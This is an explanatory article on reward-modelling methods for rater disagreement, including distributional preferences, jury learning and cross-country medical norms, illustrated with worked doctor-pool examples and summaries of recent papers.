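In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model has two outputs for each answer: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together they describe a bell curve of possible scores. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is the chance that a random draw from a's curve is higher than a random draw from b's:

$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

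Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1.645 into 95%. When a rater prefers a, the training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The method therefore needs only ordinary comparisons and no information about the raters.

Suppose answer 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 2, and answer 2 has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2. The difference in means divided by the combined spread is 0.2/2.01, or about 0.10, so answer 1 wins 54% of comparisons. Many other pairs of curves would also give 54%, so the spreads have to be inferred from comparisons with other answers. Against a poor answer with a mean of −2 and a spread of 0.2, answer 2 would almost never lose, while answer 1 would lose 11% of the time. Because answer 1 beats answer 2 more often than not but loses to the poor answer more often than answer 2 does, it must have the wider spread.

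A cautious developer might then compare answers by the 5th percentile, the score that 95% of draws exceed, instead of the mean. The 5th percentile is 0.5 − 1.645 × 2, or −2.79, for answer 1 and −0.03 for answer 2. The developer would pick answer 2, although answer 1 has the higher mean and more often gets the higher score.

The choice of rule matters just as much in the cough pool, where 55% of the doctors rank N > D > P and 45% rank D > P > N. Give N a mean of 1 and a spread of 10, D a mean of 0, and P a mean of −1, with spreads of 0.2 for D and P. These curves fit the doctors' comparisons far better than single scores do:

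| Comparison | Share in the data | Bradley–Terry prediction | Prediction from means and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| N beats D | 55% | 37% | 54% |
| N beats P | 55% | 73% | 58% |
| D beats P | 100% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

Ranking by the mean puts N first, as the majority does. Under the formula, the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so any close fit must give N a higher mean than D. Ranking by the 5th percentile puts D first at −0.33, followed by P at −1.33 and N at −15.4. The same reward model can therefore rank either the majority's answer or the compromise answer first, depending on which rule the developer chooses after training.

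### Scores with two peaks

A bell curve has one peak, but doctors with opposed norms may produce two. The categorical version can represent both. It fixes a row of possible scores, which in the experiments were ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and the reward model assigns each answer a probability at every point. The predicted chance that a beats b is

$$\Pr(a\text{ beats }b)=\sum_{i>j}p_i(a)\,p_j(b)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

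The first sum covers the cases where a's draw is higher, and the second counts ties as half a win. The loss is again the negative logarithm.

This version can fit the cough pool exactly if N has a 55% probability of scoring 1 and a 45% probability of scoring 0, while D always scores 0.44 and P always scores 0.11. N then beats each rival 55% of the time, and D always beats P. But D could always score 0.89 instead without changing any prediction. N's mean is 0.55, so N has the highest mean if D scores 0.44, but D has the highest if it scores 0.89. So even this version doesn't determine which answer the doctors value most on average.

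Training also affects the width of the distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading probability over several points, which made training more stable. Some of the spread therefore comes from the bonus rather than from the raters.

Ratings of a single answer sometimes have two peaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, found separate clusters in the helpfulness ratings of 28% of the answers in HelpSteer2, and both low and high ratings for 24%. With only three to five raters per answer, one stray rating can create a second cluster, so these figures probably overstate how often raters really split into groups. Their reward model doesn't assume that scores follow a distribution of any particular shape. It turns random noise into a score in ten steps, and repeating this 32 times for one answer gives a sample of scores.

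The samples had several peaks for 63% of the answers with polarised ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several peaks therefore suggest that raters disagree, but a developer who relied on them would get many false alarms. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also proposes using score distributions with several peaks to represent conflicting raters.

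### Measuring hidden context with r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a measure they call r²:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{E}(\sigma^2)}$$

The numerator is the variance of the answers' means, and E(σ²) is the average variance within an answer. The ratio r² is the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context. For the two answers in the worked example, the variance of the means is 0.01 and the average variance within an answer is 2.02, so r² is about 0.005.

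They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with two halves. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. When the halves are merged, the hidden context is which of these two objectives the rater was given.

The first attempt failed because most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models could infer from the prompt which objective applied and scored the answers accordingly. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. The failure is evidence that one pooled reward model can learn two standards and switch between them when the prompt shows which to use.

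After the relabelling, r² fell when the two objectives were combined:

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In the same experiment, ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their scores made the reward models less likely to favour unsafe answers and reduced their accuracy in judging helpfulness by at most two percentage points.

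This was a favourable test for r², because the team had mixed two sharply different objectives in equal parts. A national norm that affected one comparison in ten would lower r² much less. A single value is also hard for a developer to interpret, partly because random errors lower r² too. The 0.53 looks low beside 0.89 and 0.77, but the team could calculate those two figures only because it knew the objective behind each comparison. Without a record of the raters' countries, a developer would have nothing to compare the combined figure with.

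Another problem is that comparisons don't determine the scale of the spreads. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number, leaves the predictions unchanged. Neither change affects r². But raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so in principle each prompt could have its own multiplier, which would change r² without changing the predictions. A wider spread for answers about coughs than for answers about chest pain would then be weak evidence that doctors disagree more about coughs.

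Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two yes-or-no quality labels for each answer. Suppose one label records whether an answer is acceptable (a score of at least 0) and the other whether it is good (at least 1). If 60% of doctors would call N acceptable and 55% would call it good, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of about 2 and a spread of about 8. Only 5% of doctors would call N acceptable but not good, which is a sign of polarisation.

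In the experiments, however, the labels came from another reward model or a language model judge, not from a panel of raters. The table shows the results for reward models trained on MultiPref and tested on two public benchmarks:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean and variance, with quality labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

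Adding a spread of scores made little difference to accuracy without the judge's quality labels. With the labels, accuracy improved on only one benchmark, and some of that gain may have come from the judge's knowledge, which the Bradley–Terry model didn't receive. In medicine, the labels could also bring the judge's own practice norm into the reward model.

### Who disagrees, and why?

A wide spread of scores for answer N could mean that the doctors follow opposed norms, misread the question or click carelessly. The spread also doesn't show which doctors are on each side. The method learns a separate distribution for each answer, so it doesn't record that the doctors who value N most value P least.

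The predictions are also less accurate, because the method draws the two answers' scores independently, as if each came from a different doctor. Suppose N′ is a version of N that adds a list of warning signs. Every doctor prefers N′ to N, but 55% of the pool prefers both to D and 45% prefers D to both. In the categorical version, N and N′ each have a 55% chance of a high score and a 45% chance of a low one. Even if N′ scores slightly higher than N at both ends, it loses whenever its draw is low and N's is high, which happens about 25% of the time (0.45 × 0.55). The reward model would predict that N′ wins about 75% of comparisons with N, even though every doctor prefers N′.

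Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object to using separate distributions in tasks with several steps. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot about a cough and later about an earache. If it advises against antibiotics both times, it pleases the restrictive country's doctors twice and a prescribing country's doctors never. If it advises against them once and recommends them once, it pleases each group once. Separate distributions can't show that the second course is fairer, because they don't link a group's views on the two questions. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't consider this a problem for single chatbot answers, whose risk depends only on their own distributions. The risk of an answer scored alone does depend only on its own distribution, but the example of N′ shows that comparisons between single answers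 can go wrong too.

Cautious scoring has a more serious drawback in medicine. In the cough pool, ranking by the 5th percentile put N last, below P, which no doctor puts first. If the restrictive country is right about coughs, the cautious rule rejects the correct answer because 45% of the pool disagrees with it. When scores have two peaks, any group larger than 5% of the pool can pull an answer's 5th percentile down to that group's own low score. At the 1st percentile, just over 1% of the pool is enough. Such a veto makes sense when raters object that an answer is dangerous, but less sense when doctors in one country object to sound practice in another.

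A milder use of the spread is to identify decisions that a person should check. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of decisions their reward model was least certain about, its accuracy on the rest of one benchmark rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Making the model more cautious in every case, by subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score, improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

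### Several complete reward functions

Another approach is to keep several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* gives each function a weight and treats the weights as votes. For two answers y and z, the share of votes for y is

$$\hat p(y\succ z)=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(z)\big]$$

where α_j is the weight of function j, and the bracket counts as 1 if that function scores y higher and 0 if not. The set is pairwise calibrated if these shares match the shares of raters on every pair. In the cough pool, one function that ranks N > D > P with a weight of 0.55 and another that ranks D > P > N with a weight of 0.45 match all three pairs. Both functions can also rank N′ just above N, so the set would predict the unanimous preference correctly.

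The set of reward functions can be small even if the pool of raters is large. If a developer could copy the rankings of k randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error in the vote share on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the vote shares would typically be within about 10 percentage points of the raters' shares, however many raters there were. The paper proves a general result of this kind and shows that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. Its practical method therefore adds one function at a time, trains each on the existing set's remaining errors, and then readjusts the weights.

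On four datasets, sets of two to four functions usually matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single function, and the gains tapered off after about six. The comparison puts the single function at a disadvantage because it treats the function as predicting that every rater will choose the same answer. On a pair that splits 55–45, its squared error is at least 0.45², or about 0.20. A Bradley–Terry model that predicted 55% for the same pair would have no error if the test used its predicted probability. The result shows that a few functions can together represent a split, but not that they predict it better than an ordinary reward model does.

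The functions also might not correspond to real groups of doctors, because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same splits. The paper acknowledges that comparisons without rater identities can't show which mixture is real, and its method is meant only to match the comparisons.

A developer can train a separate chatbot on each function and then show the user every chatbot's answer, choose the chatbot that suits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights. Showing a patient both N and D, with the reasons for each, would at least reveal the disagreement. The paper warns that on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer may be safer than one that mirrors the population.

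### Pareto-optimal functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also learn a set of functions, but they look for Pareto-optimal ones instead of trying to match each group's share of the raters. A function is Pareto-optimal if no other function agrees with all the same comparisons and at least one more. They prove that if raters make no random errors, whatever is best for one group is Pareto-optimal for the pooled comparisons. A search for such functions could therefore find each group's standard without knowing which raters belong to which group.

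The search begins with many random functions and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps the functions that agree with the first comparison, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining functions. When one function is left, the search saves it and starts again with a new order. After enough rounds, it makes small random changes to the saved functions and repeats the process.

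Some Pareto-optimal functions match no rater's views. In the cough pool, the ranking P > N > D is Pareto-optimal even though every doctor prefers D to P. It agrees with the delaying country's doctors that P beats N and with the restrictive country's doctors that N beats D, and no ranking can agree with both of those comparisons and also put D above P. If the search starts with functions for all six possible rankings and has equally many comparisons of each pair, it will save P > N > D about 8% of the time and D > N > P, which no doctor holds either, about 25% of the time. One mistaken click at the start of the order can also eliminate every function that represents a real group.

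A developer can filter out such functions with a few comparisons from a known group. In a simulation with two hidden groups, the team chose a function for each group using a sample 2% the size of the training data, and the chosen functions reproduced both groups' preferences. An older method given the same information reproduced only one group's preferences. With doctors as raters, the developer would need to know the country of at least a few of them.

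The team also applied the search to the final layer of a language model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average of the resulting functions' scores was 66.1% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for a standard reward model, but it favoured unsafe answers less often. The team didn't check whether any function represented a particular group of people.

### A mixture of answers

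Nash learning from human feedback works from comparisons instead of scores. It uses a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of raters would prefer each, and training pits the chatbot's answers against those from its earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is a maximal lottery, the mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries as a voting rule, and Peter Fishburn developed them.

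The probabilities are easy to calculate when majority preferences among three answers form a cycle. Suppose 40% of doctors rank the answers N > D > P, 35% rank them D > P > N, and 25% rank them P > N > D.

| Majority result | Share for the winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| N beats D | 65% | 30 points |
| D beats P | 75% | 50 points |
| P beats N | 60% | 20 points |

In such a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so N gets 50%, P gets 30% and D gets 20%. Against an opponent that always gives N, this mixture gains 6 points from P (0.3 × 20) and loses 6 points from D (0.2 × 30), so they tie. The mixture also ties with an opponent that always gives D or always gives P.

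A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same doctors would rank D first, because D has the highest average win rate (55%, against 52.5% for N and 42.5% for P). The maximal lottery gives D the lowest probability. Neither result is obviously better for patients. Under the lottery, three in ten of them would get an immediate antibiotic.

The lottery handles repeated answers better than average win rates do. Adding an exact copy of P doesn't change P's total probability in the lottery, but extra copies of P can make a Bradley–Terry model rank D first instead of N. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the lottery, however small the difference in wording.

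Nash learning also preserves less of the raters' disagreement than its mixtures suggest. It mixes answers only when majorities form a cycle or tie, so a 55% majority for N over both rivals has the same effect as a unanimous one.

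## How does jury learning decide whose standard counts?

Jury learning predicts each rater's judgement separately and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count. A spread of scores can show that doctors disagree about an answer, but jury learning also keeps track of which doctors are on each side. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for detecting toxic online comments and suggested medical decisions as a future use.

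### From ratings to a verdict

The method starts with an ordinary set of ratings, in which a few people rate each item. The developer also has to know who gave each rating and which groups that person belongs to. A short survey can collect the group information when raters sign up. For doctors, it might ask about country, specialty and years of experience.

A model then learns to predict how any rater in the dataset would judge a new item. Film recommendation systems make similar predictions, but they can usually use other people's ratings of the same film. Nobody has rated the new item here, so the model has to rely on the item's text. It combines three kinds of embedding, which are lists of numbers that the model learns. The text embedding comes from a language model and represents the item. The group embeddings let the model apply what it learns from one Norwegian doctor to others. The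 rater embedding represents how an individual differs from her groups. A neural network uses all of these to predict the rating.

Next, the developer allocates the jury's seats (12 by default). Each seat can go to a particular rater, to a group such as British doctors, or to a combination such as British paediatricians. The program fills each seat with a random rater who fits the description, then predicts that rater's judgement. The jury's result is the majority vote for yes-or-no questions and the average for ratings.

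A single draw might pick unusual jurors, so the program draws many juries with the same allocation (100 in the experiments) and takes the median result as the verdict. This method, called median of means, limits the effect of a few bad predictions, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes about most of the jurors. The share of juries that reach the same decision shows how much the verdict depends on the draw.

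### A jury of clinicians

Suppose 80% of country X's clinicians and 30% of country Y's would accept answer A, and the model predicts every clinician correctly. In a jury with eight X seats and four Y seats, average support is

$$\frac{8\times 0.80+4\times 0.30}{12}\approx 0.63$$

so the jury accepts the answer. With four X seats and eight Y seats, support falls to 47% and the jury rejects it, although no clinician has changed her mind.

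These percentages are averages, and individual juries vary. If acceptance takes more than half the votes, about 78% of juries with eight X seats accept the answer. Of juries with four X seats, 27% accept it and another 25% tie six to six. A developer who drew only one jury could easily get an atypical result.

Gordon and colleagues also search for the "counterfactual jury", the jury that reverses a verdict with the fewest changed seats. Answer A needs at least five X seats, which give it 51% support. Moving one seat from Y to X would therefore reverse the rejection, while reversing the acceptance would require moving four seats from X to Y. If a single seat can reverse a verdict, the developer's allocation of seats matters at least as much as the clinicians' opinions.

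### The toxicity experiments

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated the toxicity of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4, with about five ratings per comment. They tested how closely different models could predict an individual's rating of a new comment.

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only, trained on pooled ratings | 0.90 |
| Text and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
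| Text, groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Knowing the individual rater accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The pooled model was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

The team tested whole juries on comments that ten people had rated. Jury learning predicted the average of those ten ratings with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the pooled model.

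The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill 12 jury seats for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the resulting juries. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people.

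On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to concern divisive comments, on which two raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments. But the change of jurors may not explain all the reversals, because the standard classifier was also a different model. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the dataset's mix of raters would have isolated the effect of changing the jurors. The evidence that the method represented the chosen jurors is stronger. On comments they had rated, its average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

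### From verdicts to rewards

A jury's output can serve as a reward. The program predicts how the jurors would judge each chatbot answer and uses the level of support as the score. Suppose 50% of X's clinicians and 70% of Y's would accept a rival answer, B.

| Jury | Support for A | Support for B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 X seats, 4 Y seats | 63% | 57% |
| 4 X seats, 8 Y seats | 47% | 63% |

Training would favour A with the X-majority jury and B with the Y-majority jury. If the developer used only the yes-or-no verdict, the X-majority jury would accept both answers, so training would favour neither.

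Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the method from ratings to preferences. Each juror is a small personal reward model, built as a weighted mixture of functions that all jurors share:

$$r_n(y)=\sum_k w_{nk}\,v_k(y)$$

The v's are the shared functions and the w's are juror n's weights. Adding a juror requires estimating only a few weights, and Freedman cites a study in which ten comparisons per person were enough. A language model then proposes several answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The jury chooses among finished answers and doesn't change how the language model works.

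Freedman tested this on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting by hand how much each group valued care, equality, authority and three other moral concerns. When all 30 jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the seats were split equally among the centuries, the rules agreed in one of three cases. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first choices usually picked the 16th-century jury's favourite, while the Borda and Copeland rules usually picked the 20th-century jury's.

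The simulation can't show how often this happens with real people, but the cough pool has the same problem. A majority vote on each pair picks N and a Borda count picks D, so a developer has to choose a voting rule as well as the jurors.

Professional standards change, so a jury can also become outdated. Freedman proposes adding new raters each period and removing the oldest. If the population's values shift by at most δ per period and the jury keeps raters from the last ω periods, keeping the earlier raters adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury's values and the population's. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but leaves fewer jurors.

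*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to using a jury in training. Its language model plans trips for groups of travellers who want different things. A language model judge usually gives each plan one overall score, implicitly weighting each traveller's preferences as it does so. These weights are unstable. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

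The team's method sets each traveller's weight before the judge receives any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. It then scores the plan separately for each traveller and uses the weighted sum of these scores as the reward.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
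| Separate scores with fixed weights | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training on one overall score made the plans more useful but less fair. Training on separate scores improved both usefulness and fairness. The fixed weights may not explain all of that improvement, because the method also checked facts with software tools, and the team didn't train a version with equal weights. The method's "jurors" were a language model's estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be. Neither Freedman nor Zheng and colleagues trained a chatbot on the predicted votes of real raters.

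### Juries of language models

In recent work on medical AI, "jury" often refers instead to a panel of language models that judge an answer themselves. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which at least three models judge each answer and the developer takes a majority vote or an average. In *MedHELM* (2025), for example, three models rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the average of the nine ratings. As with a single AI judge, the models' practice norms can affect the result.

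Such juries can work well on narrow factual questions. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), ten models judged whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. On one set of summaries, their agreement with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81 (kappa), against 0.67 for a single physician. Juries do less well on questions that need more judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which pooling five models' verdicts improved agreement with clinicians only slightly. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians, and pooling their verdicts didn't improve agreement with the clinicians.

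Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers an explanation. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and they tended to make the same mistakes. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%.

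### Few ratings and group stereotypes

Jury learning depends on accurate predictions of how each juror would rate. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) retested it on five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. It was often the second-best method, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, where Gordon and colleagues had reported good results. One possible reason is that a rater embedding helps little when the model has never seen that person's ratings, and only 40% of the raters in the new toxicity test appeared in both the training and test data, compared with 85–92% on the other datasets.

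The team's model sends each prediction to parts of the network that can specialise in particular groups. It beat the other methods for every group on the toxicity data and matched or beat them on ratings of doctor-patient communication.

Medical datasets may have plenty of ratings per person but too few people. The HealthBench physicians made more than 300 judgements each on average, which might be enough to learn an individual's habits. But OpenAI's wider pool averages only about four physicians per country, so a typical country couldn't fill five jury seats. With four, the same doctors would sit on every jury, and redrawing the juries wouldn't show how other doctors in that country might have voted. Gordon and colleagues' software rejects groups that are too small and prompts the developer to collect more data.

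When the model has little data on a juror, it has to predict her vote from her groups, which can turn a statistical tendency into a stereotype. Suppose the only data is that 80% of X's clinicians and 30% of Y's accept answer A. If the model picks the likelier vote for each juror, it will predict that every X juror accepts and every Y juror rejects. With five X seats and seven Y seats, predicted support would be 42% instead of 51%, and the jury would wrongly reject A. Averaging the probabilities would give the right total, but it would make every jury look the same and hide the disagreement within each country.

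Gordon and colleagues reply that their method models individuals for this reason, and that their interface shows each juror alongside the rest of the group. Other research supports modelling individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added demographic groups to a model of individual raters, using the same toxicity data, and found no significant improvement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that people's past ratings helped a model predict their judgements far more than their gender, age, race and education did.

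*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) suggests using written descriptions of raters' values, which a language model infers from their ratings, instead of demographic labels. These profiles carried more information than demographics, and grouping raters by profile explained their judgements better. A medical developer could allocate jury seats by approach to care, such as a willingness to wait before treating, instead of by country. But a doctor's country determines much of her training and the guidelines she follows, so it may predict her judgements better than age or gender predicts a lay rater's.

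### What a vote can settle

An openly chosen allocation of seats can still be wrong. If X's clinicians accept answer A because of an unwarranted habit, giving them more seats adds votes for the mistake. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group or choose prejudiced jurors. They defend the method as a transparent procedure, not as a guarantee of fair results, and they want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it.

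In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the developer's standards to new cases, provide evidence about a fact, or exercise authority as representatives of a population. Coyne places jury learning under authority because it gives weight to people for who they are, but treats whether a medication dose is correct as a question of evidence. For such questions, raters should have relevant expertise, and their votes matter only because they may be right.

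Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. But doctors who have learned the same norm don't make independent errors. By the formula Kohli uses, 100 doctors whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3 count as only about three independent votes.

Coyne advises separating questions of fact from questions of value and collecting judgements on each in a suitable way. For a cough, clinical trials can show how much an antibiotic shortens the illness. A jury is better suited to deciding how to weigh a small benefit to the patient against the spread of resistant bacteria. Gordon and colleagues suggest a similar medical use, in which the jurors share a particular patient's preferences about quality of life. A single rating of the whole answer mixes facts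 with values, so a developer who followed Coyne's advice would have to ask raters about them separately.

Another risk is that a developer will blame the jury for a bad answer. Gordon and colleagues insist that organisations remain responsible for their systems' decisions. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents raters as independent while keeping control of the outcome. A developer has much of that control if it chooses the jurors, the voting rule and the candidate answers.

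### Rules for allocating seats

Suppose X has five times the population of Y, but two-thirds of the chatbot's users live in Y. Different rules then lead to different verdicts on answer A:

| Basis for the seats | X seats | Y seats | Support for A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 | 2 | 72% | Accept |
| Equal seats for each country | 6 | 6 | 55% | Accept |
| Share of the chatbot's users | 4 | 8 | 47% | Reject |
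| Country of the user asking: X | 12 | 0 | 80% | Accept |
| Country of the user asking: Y | 0 | 12 | 30% | Reject |

Allocating jury seats by population treats people equally, which is reasonable when the question is about the public's values. But a large population doesn't make a country's medicine better, and small countries would usually be outvoted. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they can expect to be in the majority on other issues, but a small country whose practice norms consistently differ from its neighbours' may never be in the majority.

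Giving each country equal seats keeps large countries from outvoting small ones. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations, similarly gives seven simulated types of commenter equal shares, whatever their real numbers, because this makes the results easier to interpret. The drawback of equal seats is that each person in Y has five times as much influence as each person in X. The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Counting two regions of Y separately would give Y two-thirds of the seats and reverse the verdict.

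Allocating jury seats in proportion to users favours the people the advice will affect. But if a chatbot has users in many countries, the largest national group could impose its norm on the rest, and the advice might change whenever the company entered a new market.

Matching the jury to the user's country avoids this. Gordon and colleagues call a jury whose composition depends on the item a "conditional jury". Matching by country makes sense where countries have good reason to practise differently, but if Y's clinicians are wrong, patients in Y would continue to get bad advice.

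Expertise is the best basis for choosing jurors on factual questions, and it can make the national split irrelevant. If only 40% of infectious disease specialists in each country would accept answer A, a jury of specialists would reject it however the developer divided the seats between countries. But expertise is hard to measure fairly. As with the test questions used to screen raters, an answer key based on X's guidelines would favour X's clinicians.

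## Can a reward model apply the standard of the user's country?

Matching a jury to the user's country works only if the developer knows which country that is. An ordinary reward model has to infer it from clues in the user's question. A fever of 102 degrees suggests the United States, where people measure temperature in Fahrenheit. The word "paracetamol" suggests another country, because Americans call the drug acetaminophen. The language of the question is another clue, and some users say where they live.

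### How a cue changes what the model learns

Emergency numbers are a clear example, because the right answer depends entirely on the country. The number is 911 in the United States, 999 in the United Kingdom and 000 in Australia. Suppose 60% of the raters who judge English-language questions are American, 30% British and 10% Australian. Each rater judges only questions from their own country, prefers an answer with that country's number, and is indifferent between the other two.

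For a question x, the reward model learns from a mixture of the raters' preferences:

$$\Pr(y\succ z\mid x)=\sum_c \Pr(c\mid x)\,\Pr\nolimits_c(y\succ z\mid x)$$

Here Pr(c | x) is the share of raters from country c among those who judge questions like x, and Pr_c is the share of that country's raters who prefer y to z. A cue changes the first of these. Suppose "paracetamol" appears in 5% of British and Australian questions but in only 0.1% of American ones:

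| Cue in the question | American raters | British raters | Australian raters | Number ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 911 |
| "Paracetamol" | 3% | 73% | 24% | 999 |
| "I live in Sydney" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 000 |

When a prompt gives no clue to the user's country, the reward model scores the most common emergency number highest. If the last training step magnifies that preference, nearly all of these users get 911, which is wrong for 40% of them. The word "paracetamol" rules out most Americans but doesn't distinguish British users from Australians, so about a quarter of the people who use it would still get the wrong number.

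When the country is unclear, a developer might want the reward model to prefer an answer that lists all three numbers. Whether it does depends on the size of the largest group of raters. Suppose every rater ranks the list below their own number but above the two foreign numbers, and all four answers are equally common. Under the Borda count, the list ranks first only if every country supplies less than 60% of the raters. At exactly 60%, as here, it ties with 911.

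Cues also help only if raters mostly judge questions from their own country. If the developer assigned questions at random, 60% of the raters judging a question from Sydney would be American. An American doctor can look up Australia's emergency number, but a doctor from the restrictive country in the cough example may still prefer no antibiotic when judging a question from the prescribing country. The reward model would then learn the same mixture of norms for both countries.

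Reward models can pick up cues from the prompt, as they did in the distributional preference learning experiments before the researchers relabelled the data. But these cues can mislead, because a place named in a question isn't always the user's location. Oh and colleagues give the example of a participant in Mexico who asked a chatbot whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza.

### When language stands in for country

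Language is the only cue to the user's country that every question contains, and it is often a poor one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* points out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people have different health systems, clinical norms and resources.

The risk is greatest for people who share a language with a much larger group of raters from other countries. Suppose someone in western Kenya, where malaria is common, asks in English about a two-day fever. If American and British doctors supplied most of the English-language ratings, the reward model might favour advice to rest and drink fluids over advice to get a malaria test. The same question in Swahili might get a better answer if East African doctors had judged the Swahili questions. The simplest remedy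 is for the chatbot to ask where the user is, which raters can reward.

A fixed rubric can apply another country's standards even when the setting is clear. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency* describes a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health in local languages. HealthBench's criteria penalised the chatbot because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice omitted US federal law.

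### Tests across languages

M-RewardBench, the usual multilingual test of reward models, translates pairs of answers with a known winner. *mR3* (2025) reports that reward models still did worse in other languages than in English, although *CroCo* (2026) found that newer models beat the older ones on this test. But the winner is the same in every language, so a high score shows only that a reward model applies one standard consistently.

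In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four language model judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, and the reward models scored English lowest. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cut-off score for both languages, however, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

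This shift in scores between languages seems to come partly from the models' uncertainty, because they gave higher scores to text they predicted less well, even though it looks like a difference in raters' strictness. A high score for advice in Ukrainian is therefore not evidence that a reward model has learned Ukrainian doctors' standard. The shift cancels out when all the candidate answers are in one language, but otherwise training could reward a chatbot for switching languages.

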